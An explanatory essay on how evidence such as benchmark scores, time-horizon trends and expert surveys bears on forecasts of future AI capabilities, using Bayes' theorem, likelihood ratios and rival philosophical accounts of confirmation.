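# Evidence for Claims about Future AI Capabilities: Confirmation and Bayesian Support

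## What it means for evidence to support a claim about future AI

A capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some later date. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, and forecasters cite test scores, growth curves and the judgement of specialists as evidence for them. How well this evidence supports a forecast is a question for confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how observations bear on hypotheses, and for Bayesian statistics, which treats support as a change in probability.

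One claim about future AI is that by the end of 2029 an AI system will complete, without human help, software projects that take a skilled professional a month. Some of its defenders cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in one software benchmark that would take people more than eight hours. The benchmark belongs to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs Cotra. Other defenders cite the trend that Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

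A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long a system can run by itself. It adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks, most of which human experts have also attempted.

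Scaling laws are another kind of evidence. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Experiments can also provide evidence. In one that METR reported in November 2026, models tried to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If anything, this is evidence against the claim, since a month-long project requires a good deal of judgement. People also cite expert opinion, such as the forecasts that Cotra publishes.

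Evidence can support a claim about future AI without implying that the claim is true. *Confirmation Theory* (Maher, 2005) starts from the point that observations concern particular facts in the present and past, and no set of them logically entails a prediction. They can, however, make the prediction more or less probable.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, so her credence that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours was 0.2. A person's credence before taking account of a piece of evidence is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior.

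The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, calls this an "unfortunate, but now unavoidable, choice of terminology", and it can mislead readers into thinking that a high likelihood is enough for strong support. Suppose AI will be able to complete month-long projects by 2029. Then next year's best model will almost certainly beat this year's on coding benchmarks, so that result has a high likelihood on the claim. But next year's model will probably beat this year's even if AI can't complete such projects until 2040. The strength of the support depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its likelihood on a rival. If the two likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06, and the evidence barely favors the first hypothesis.

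Bayes' theorem gives the exact rule for combining a prior with a likelihood ratio. Write H for the claim, ¬H for its negation and E for the evidence. The probability that H and E are both true can be built up in either order:

P(H | E) × P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The same equation holds with ¬H in place of H:

P(¬H | E) × P(E) = P(E | ¬H) × P(¬H)

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. Dividing the first equation by the second makes P(E) cancel and leaves:

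odds of H given E = (P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)) × odds of H

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The main practical advantage of this form is that it leaves out P(E), the probability of the evidence across every hypothesis anyone might hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes P(E) as usually difficult, even impossible, to assess.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster initially gives the running claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the time horizon on METR's tasks kept doubling at least every seven months through 2027. She thinks this evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 0.43. Counting a hundred possible futures gives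 the same result. The claim is true in 20 of them, and 18 of those show the fast doubling. It is false in the other 80, and 24 of those also show the fast doubling. The fast doubling therefore occurs in 42 futures, and the claim is true in 18 of them.

If the doubling fails to appear, her credence has to fall. The likelihood of that outcome is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, a ratio of 1 to 7, which lowers her credence from 0.2 to about 0.03. A forecaster who would count a fast year as evidence for the claim must also count a slow year as evidence against it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a real example. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. By then, progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate and the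 eight-hour horizon had not been reached, so he revised his forecast accordingly.

The formula can also be used to infer how strong the evidence must have been for someone from how much they changed their mind. By 5 March 2026, Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. If that guess was her median, her credence in "more than 40 hours" had risen from 0.2 to at least 0.5, and her odds from 1:4 to at least 1:1. So either the intervening evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 4 or more, or she had also come to think her January prior was wrong. The evidence was a measured horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours, together with reports of AI agents building a web browser and a C compiler.

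The number people most often get wrong, I would suggest to any forecaster, is the 0.3.

 

A claim about future AI could be false in many different futures, so the likelihood of the evidence on ¬H is an average over those futures, weighted by how probable each is if the claim is false. If there are two such futures, for example, progress might stall in one, giving fast doubling through 2027 a probability of only 0.1. In the other, AI systems keep improving on tests but can't carry the skill over to real projects, and fast doubling has a probability of 0.9, the same as if the claim is true. A forecaster who gives the stall three quarters of the weight gets a likelihood of 0.3 on ¬H, a likelihood ratio of 3 and a posterior of 0.43. One who gives it a quarter gets a likelihood of 0.7, a ratio of about 1.3 and a posterior of 0.24. They start from the same prior and data but reach different posteriors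 because they disagree about how the claim is likely to fail if it is false.

Real evidence is often open to more than one interpretation. In the autumn of 2026, METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations". When two interpretations predict the same observation about equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and better access doesn't change that by itself.

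### Raising a probability and making it high

"The evidence supports the claim" can mean that the evidence raised the claim's probability, or that the claim is now probable. Maher calls these incremental and absolute confirmation, and shows that even Carl Hempel, who wrote a classic paper on the subject, failed to keep them separate. Rudolf Carnap called the absolute notion "firmness", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation puts its usual threshold at a probability of one half. Philosophers still argue over which notion should be called confirmation, but for a forecaster it matters more which one a speaker means.

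Maher's example is a fair coin and the hypothesis that it will land heads a thousand times running. A first toss of heads doubles the probability of the hypothesis, which remains absurdly small. The same happens with less extreme numbers:

| Prior | Posterior after a likelihood ratio of 3 | after 10 | after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

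A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence, stronger than most single benchmark results could provide. Yet it raises the probability of a claim that starts at 0.01 to only about 0.09, so the claim is still more than 90% likely to be false. Similarly, evidence with a ratio of one half counts against a claim, but it lowers a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.90.

One result can also support two forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to AI first being able to complete month-long projects by the end of 2027, 0.3 to this happening in 2028 or 2029, and 0.6 to it happening later or never. A surprisingly good model then comes out. She thinks the probability of seeing such a model was 0.6 if the first forecast is true, 0.4 if the second is, and 0.2 if the third is. Her new probabilities for the three forecasts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The result supports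 both of the earlier forecasts because it raised the probability of each, so advocates of either can cite it honestly, though neither forecast is more likely than not.

If evidence raises the probability of H, it also raises the probability of the bundled claim "H and X" for any X that has nothing to do with the evidence, as Maher notes. Suppose H is the software claim, and X is an independent claim about the economy with a probability of 0.1. When the probability of H rises from 0.2 to 0.43, the probability of "H and X" rises from 0.02 to 0.043, even though the probability of X has not changed. Kwa and colleagues avoid this kind of bundling by stating that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software tasks, and by distinguishing this from an AI that outperforms most experts at a month of any kind of work.

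### Why the future is different

Unlike the running claim, the claim that Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours is about a system that already exists. Even this claim is hard to establish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. More and better tests of Opus 4.6 would reduce this problem, though.

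Tests on Opus 4.6 cannot settle what a model released in 2029 will be able to do, because that model has not been trained and its developers may not yet have chosen their methods. All the evidence comes from earlier systems, and it supports a claim about the later model only if we assume that some pattern will continue, such as a growth rate, a scaling law, or the link between test scores and useful work. Philosophers call this an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further assumption that a hypothesis needs before it predicts any observation. Claims about existing systems also need auxiliary assumptions, but testers can often check those directly.

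A working month is about 167 hours, fourteen times Opus 4.6's measured horizon, or a little under four doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 207 days, the long-run pace that Kwa and colleagues found, a model would reach a working month in the spring of 2028. If it doubles about every 135 days, the pace that Greenblatt reported for 2025, a model would get there in the summer of 2027. Both dates are more than a year before the end of 2029, so most of the doubt about the claim has to be about whether the growth lasts and whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects.

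Kwa and colleagues extrapolate that AI will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It excludes future changes in the trend and the gap between tests and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty, so readers who treat the interval as the total uncertainty will be far too confident.

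It is better to assign a probability to the assumption that the growth will last and carry over. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.8 if the assumption is true and 0.1 if it is false. Someone who gives the assumption a probability of 0.8 arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the claim, while someone who gives it 0.3 arrives at 0.31. They could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false.

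The evidence about the assumption itself is contested. The early-2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and could not continue once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the measure instead. Reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling time may therefore conceal uneven progress in ability.

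The most direct challenge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026), which compares time horizons for actual tasks inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimates convert a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even a rough estimate of the gap matters for the running claim, though, because a constant factor of 33 is about five more doublings. If each doubling takes 135 days, they would delay the arrival of month-long projects from the summer of 2027 to the spring of 2029, just inside the deadline. If each takes 207 days, they would delay it to early 2031. If the gap is widening, as Naam also finds, both dates are too early.

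## Stating the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

When a projected date falls only a few months before a deadline, whether the claim comes true can depend on its wording. "A skilled professional", "a month" and "without human help" can each be read loosely or strictly. Governments may also have to act on claims like this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that officials rethink plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or once they have "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Two officials observing the same laboratory could disagree for years about whether its research had been "substantially" automated.

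### Rewriting "human-level AI by 2030"

The phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which tasks or which humans. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asks about machines that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Both use the term "high-level machine intelligence", but someone could easily expect machines to meet the first definition decades before the second.

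Even the share of work specified in a claim can greatly change the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave even odds that AI would be able to automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

Choosing software as the task, as the running claim does, gives a first rewrite:

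> By 2030, an AI system will complete large software projects.

"Large" needs a measure. Human working time is the usual one, but it depends on whose time. A developer who knows the code will often finish far sooner than an equally skilled newcomer. An AI system usually comes to a project as a newcomer, so newcomers are the fairer comparison:

> By 2030, an AI system will complete software projects that take an experienced professional, new to the code, 150 to 200 working hours.

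"Will complete" could still mean once, usually or nearly always. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% success was 3.4 hours by the end of that year. Cotra's median forecast in January, for 50% success by the same date, was 24 hours, about seven times as long. The forecasters were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the success rate.

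The forecaster also has to say how much money and what human help the system may use. Without a spending limit, a success that cost a million dollars would count. A ban on all human contact would be too strict, because a professional on a month-long project would ask the client questions. A reasonable compromise is to let people explain what the software should do, but not how to build it.

"By 2030" is ambiguous too. The running claim takes it to mean before 2030 begins, but doesn't specify whether the model must only exist by then or must also have been tested. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached an 80% time horizon of three hours in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute put the best figure on 20 April at 1.5 hours, and METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May. The most likely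 explanation for the discrepancy is that Todd uses the date the model was released and the institute uses the date METR published its result. A gap of a few weeks between those dates could change whether a forecast counts as correct if it fell in December.

Someone must also be able to tell whether the claim has come true. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The definition conveys the idea well, but no company is likely to face that choice, and outsiders could only guess how it would choose.

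With these gaps filled, and with invented but reasonable numbers, the claim becomes:

> By 31 December 2029, an AI system will exist that completes at least 20 of 40 new software projects, with one attempt at each. An independent organisation chooses the projects, each of which took 150 to 200 working hours for a professional who had at least five years' experience and was new to the code. The system may use the internet and ordinary programming tools, and may spend up to $20,000 per project. People may tell it what the software should do, but not how to build it. Three engineers, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work, decide by majority whether to accept each project. If nobody has published a result by 30 June 2030, the question is void.

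The last sentence is there because the test is expensive. Timing the human professionals alone takes about 40 months of skilled work. If a test that was never run counted as a failure, the forecaster would partly be predicting whether anyone would pay to run it.

The threshold applies to the observed score rather than to underlying ability, so a system that would succeed on 45% of all such projects has about a three in ten chance of completing at least 20 of these 40 by luck. The test is imperfect, but two judges would still agree on the result.

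Inventing borderline cases is a good way to find the remaining gaps in the claim. Suppose the system completes 21 projects, but an engineer restarts a crashed server during two of them. If two people, asked separately, disagree about whether the restarts count as help with building the software, the claim needs another sentence to settle it.

### Possible, available and routine

The rewritten claim is about what some system could do with good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. It could be true even if customers could not buy such a system and companies did not routinely give month-long projects to AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society.

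These claims need different evidence. A single well-run test can establish that something is possible, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because better elicitation might have succeeded. To learn what a released system does, testers have to use the product as customers get it. Finding out whether people use it routinely requires evidence from workplaces, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

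One observation can support the claim about possibility and count against the claim about routine use. Suppose that in mid-2029 a company shows that an unreleased model can complete month-long projects, after weeks of tuning and at ten times the cost of a professional. This would show that some system could do the work, but at a cost above the spending limit in the claim above. If routine use were only six months away, a cheap product would probably be on sale already. A forecaster might give the observation a probability of 0.1 if such projects will be routine by the end of 2029, and 0.2 if they won't. Her likelihood ratio is then one half, which lowers a credence of 0.05 in routine use to about 0.03.

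Benchmark scores and economic effects have also diverged in practice. By Todd's account, at the end of 2025 AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks. By September 2026 the FrontierMath score was 94%, yet Todd still saw no large effects on employment or economic output. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the gain in mathematical ability, and predicted mass unemployment from that alone, would have been wrong about the economy.

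Many forecasters already separate AI capabilities from their economic effects. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, goes further and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim, which may be right, is about how fast people adopt AI, so evidence that AI is improving slowly would do little to support it.

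### What the AI Impacts surveys show about wording

The best evidence that wording matters comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers answered the 2016 round, or 21% of the authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The latest round, run in December 2024 and published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

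The survey was carefully designed. According to AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ*, the team tested questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, paid respondents, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to respond. The team also randomly assigned different versions of many questions. For example, some respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by a fixed year, while others gave the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

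Changing the definition had a much larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines "could be built" to do the work of any occupation better than people and at lower cost. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these combined forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 rounds:

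| Forecast | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% probability, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% probability, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is hard to defend because it puts full automation after high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is made up of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

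Perhaps many respondents took "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Sarma and colleagues also read it that way, writing that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition only requires that machines "could be built". Or respondents may have pictured nurses and plumbers when asked about an "occupation", and the sort of thing found in benchmarks when asked about a "task". Either way, the answers depend heavily on what respondents pictured.

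This greatly weakens the survey as evidence for any particular date. Suppose the survey's answer equals the true date plus a normally distributed error. If the error is typically 20 years, an answer of 2047 is nearly 400 times as probable when the true date is 2047 as when it is 2116. But two answers 69 years apart suggest a typical error nearer 50 years, which reduces the ratio to about 2.6. That would raise a credence of 0.5 in the earlier date to only 0.72. The model is crude, but it shows why having 2,778 respondents doesn't solve the problem. A large sample averages out individual quirks but not an error shared by everyone who read the same wording.

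AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* deals with the gap by pooling answers to the two questions. On this analysis, the median expert thinks it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. This summary is better than a single year because it shows how much the experts disagree. But it doesn't show which question the respondents understood, and there is no particular reason to think that an average of two inconsistent answers is right.

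Changes between rounds are more informative than the dates themselves because the questions stayed almost the same, so much of the error from wording should cancel out. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. AI Impacts also widened the pool from two venues to six, which may account for some of the change. Still, both forecasts moved earlier, which is reasonable evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

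Better definitions would not remove every error or disagreement. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

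### When a precise proxy replaces the claim

A forecaster trying to avoid vague questions may make the opposite mistake of choosing something easy to measure and forgetting that it was a stand-in. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks in METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. This is a good question, and the answers are easy to compare. But a headline such as "experts expect AI to do a day's work by 2030" would generalize from software to all work, and from one set of tasks to whatever an employer might need.

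The rewritten claim carries the same risk. The original was about "human-level AI", but the new one is about 40 software projects, and a system could pass that test without being able to run a meeting or repair a boiler. Anyone who cares about those abilities needs to forecast them separately.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' ability to do useful work. Benchmark designers often aim to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. The researchers therefore tested leading models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude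 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This test measures much more directly whether AI can do a job, but the score is still a proxy, because it is a share of the points on a marking scheme, and an employer may have no use for a report that earns two thirds of them.

Proxies are unavoidable, so the forecaster should write down how her proxy bears on the claim she cares about. Suppose the claim is that companies will be able to hand month-long projects to AI by the end of 2029. She gives the claim a probability of 0.6 if a system passes the 40-project test and 0.1 if none does. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a pass, her credence in the claim is 0.35. A pass would raise it to 0.6, leaving a 40% chance that companies still couldn't hand over such projects. If her two probabilities were equal, the test would be irrelevant to her claim, however precisely anyone could score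 it.

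## Choosing a standard of support

Two forecasters can agree on the exact wording of a claim and on a test result but still disagree about whether the result supports the claim, often because they have different ideas of what support is. Philosophers have several accounts of support, which give different answers even in a simple case.

In this example, a forecaster starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled about every 207 days over the long run. She calculates that next year's best model should have a horizon about 3.4 times as long as this year's, and she publishes a range of 2.5 to 4.5 times. A year later, METR finds that the new best model's horizon is 3.5 times as long. She wants to know whether this supports the hypothesis that the horizon will keep doubling about every 207 days through 2029.

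Some invented numbers make the answers easier to compare. If the pace will last through 2029, the chance of a result inside her range was 0.8 rather than 1, because measurements are noisy. If growth had already slowed sharply, the chance was only 0.05. If growth is still on pace but will stop in 2028, the chance was again 0.8, because this case is the same as the first until 2028.

### Deduction and risk

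On the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and some auxiliary assumptions together entail the evidence, and the auxiliary assumptions alone do not. The forecaster needs no probabilities to apply this account. She assumes that the test questions were not in the training data, that METR's elicitation was good and that the measurement error was small. The trend hypothesis then entails a result inside her range, so the result confirms the hypothesis.

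This account has trouble with claims about the future. The claim that a 2029 model will complete month-long projects entails nothing about this year's model, so this year's result doesn't confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) makes the same point with the example that, under this account, even a million white swans would not confirm that the next swan will be white. This limitation nearly rules out using the account to forecast capabilities.

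She could add the assumption that AI will manage month-long projects in 2029 only if this year's model lands on the line. That would secure the entailment, but her opponents can do the same. Someone who thinks progress has stalled can assume that, if it has, developers will train on the test questions and push the score up to the line anyway. As a matter of logic, any hypothesis consistent with the evidence will entail it once a suitable auxiliary assumption is added. Supporters of the particle theory of light did something similar when they reworked their assumptions to recover results that wave theorists had already derived. They were plainly patching a weakness, but on the bare deductive account their theory gets as much credit as its rival.

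Karl Popper's remedy was to count only predictions that a theory's supporters had made in advance and that could have failed. He called success in such tests corroboration. The published range qualifies because a measurement of 1.4 or 6 would have refuted it, whereas a prediction that models will be better next year would hardly count as a test.

But Popper rejected any logic of induction. For him, corroboration is a record of tests passed, and it gives no reason to expect a trend to continue. He also argued that a universal law has a prior probability of zero. A law has infinitely many instances, and if each is independent and has the same probability below 1, their joint probability is zero. This argument doesn't apply to a trend with a deadline, since six more independent doublings with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.26. The argument is also weak for laws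 because, as the philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, instances of one law are unlikely to be independent. If the same causes drive every doubling, each one makes the next more probable. A forecaster can therefore follow Popper's advice to make risky predictions without accepting his view that their success gives no reason to expect the trend to continue.

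### Support as a change in probability

For a Bayesian, the result supports the trend hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Calculating the new probability requires a prior and the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, if the pace won't last through 2029, there is an 80% chance that growth has already slowed and a 20% chance that it will stop in 2028. The probability of the result if the hypothesis is false is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. It is 0.8 if the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A prior of 0.1 becomes 0.31, and a prior of 0.6 becomes 0.86. Unlike the deductive accounts, the Bayesian account gives a probability that the pace will last through 2029.

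Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability, so they have no grounds for saying that 0.31 is more reasonable than 0.86. Objective Bayesians add further constraints, sometimes strict enough to leave a single correct prior, but they have not agreed on a rule for finding it. Subjectivists often reply that people's probabilities converge as evidence accumulates, and theorems show that this happens under certain conditions. If each year's result had a likelihood ratio of 4, four results would bring both forecasters above 0.95, but 2029 would be over by then. Norton objects that, before probabilities converge, a posterior mixes opinion and real support in unknown proportions.

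Likelihoodists, notably the statistician Richard Royall, do not use prior probabilities. They hold that evidence favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The result favors "the pace will last through 2029" over "growth has already slowed" by 16 to 1, but it does not favor "the pace will last" over "growth will stop in 2028", or the reverse. A likelihoodist cannot combine these comparisons to judge whether the trend will fail, because that would require weights for the different ways it could fail. She also cannot give the probability that AI will have a particular ability by 2029.

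Contrived hypotheses are also awkward for the likelihoodist. Consider the hypothesis that growth has stalled and developers have rigged the score to land exactly on the trend line. It gives the observed result a probability of 1, so the evidence favors it over the honest trend hypothesis by 1.25 to 1. A Bayesian can give the rigging hypothesis a tiny prior. A likelihoodist has to say that the evidence slightly favors it, and that whether anyone should believe it is a separate question. This position is consistent, but it is of little help to someone who has to plan for 2029.

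### Severe tests and best explanations

For the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, passing a test is good evidence for a hypothesis if the hypothesis would have been very unlikely to pass were it false. She calls such a test severe. This standard requires no prior probability for the hypothesis, but it does require knowing how often the test procedure gives wrong results.

This year's result is a fairly severe test of the claim that growth has not slowed yet, because that claim would have had only a 5% chance of passing if it were false. It is a poor test of the claim that growth will last through 2029, which would have had an 80% chance of passing even if growth were going to stop in 2028. Experimenters can often design tests that separate rival claims, but no measurement of this year's horizon alone can distinguish growth that will last through 2029 from growth that will stop in 2028.

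Severity is most useful for judging how someone found a result. Suppose an analyst looks through 40 benchmarks and reports one where the newest model landed on its trend line. If growth has slowed on all 40, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an on-trend result anyway, the chance of at least one such result is 87%, so the search would probably have found something to report even if growth had slowed. A Bayesian would reply that the 39 other results are evidence too, and that the analyst's mistake was hiding them.

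The real disagreement between the two camps is over an experimenter who hides nothing but keeps collecting data until the evidence looks strong. Mayo thinks this weakens the test. Bayesians think it makes no difference, because the data have the same likelihoods whatever the experimenter intended. They can also point out that this strategy rarely produces strong support for a false hypothesis. Norton cites a proof that, if a hypothesis is false, the chance of ever raising its probability from p to q is at most p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)], by the experimenter's own reckoning. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, that is 1 in 81. This is reassuring about a single experimenter, but less so about a field in which hundreds of people are looking for trends.

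Inference to the best explanation supports a hypothesis because, if true, it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. A trend line by itself explains very little. One possible explanation for a new result landing on the line is the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which cannot go on for long. Another is steady growth in training compute, which could sustain the trend for as long as the spending continues. By comparing these explanations, a forecaster learns what could end the trend. Under the other accounts, she would have to think of these possibilities herself.

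She does not learn how strongly the evidence supports the better explanation. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022), Norton gives the example of J. J. Thomson, who inferred in 1897 that cathode rays were charged particles because this best explained how electric and magnetic fields bent them. Thirty years later, Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered the rays off a nickel crystal and saw a diffraction pattern, which waves best explained. Norton thinks both inferences were strong, but that their strength came from detailed facts about the experiments. He also warns, in *Author's responses* (2020), that the best available explanation may be worse than one nobody has thought of. This is a serious worry in a field as young as AI forecasting.

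### How much support?

Even Bayesians who agree on every probability can disagree about how much support the evidence provides. They have several measures to choose from, including these:

- Difference: D = P(H | E) − P(H)
- Ratio: R = P(H | E) / P(H)
- Likelihood ratio: L = P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)

Philosophers often take logarithms of R and L, which doesn't change the order in which they rank cases. For the model that landed on the line, the measures give:

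| | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Difference | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ratio | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 4 |

The result supports the hypothesis more with a prior of 0.6 than with a prior of 0.1 on the difference measure. The ratio measure gives the opposite ordering, and the likelihood ratio is the same for both priors.

*Comments and Criticism* (2000) calls the difference the most standard measure. It is the natural one for decisions. If a company would gain $10 million from preparing for a trend that lasts, and nothing otherwise, the result raises the expected gain by $2.1 million at the lower prior and $2.6 million at the higher. But the difference also depends on how probable the claim was before the result. A second result of the same strength would raise the probability from 0.31 to 0.64, a difference of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the first.

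The ratio measure equals P(E | H) / P(E), so it ranks two hypotheses on the same evidence by how probable each made that evidence, as likelihoodists would. It does badly when the prior is high. From a prior of 0.6, even conclusive proof gives a ratio of only 1.67, well below the 3.1 that one noisy result gives from a prior of 0.1. Many philosophers consider the measure inadequate because of objections like this.

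The likelihood ratio avoids both problems. If two results are independent given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it is false, their ratios multiply, so two results with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16, in either order. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche describes José Zalabardo's argument that, of four measures, only the likelihood ratio meets three reasonable conditions.

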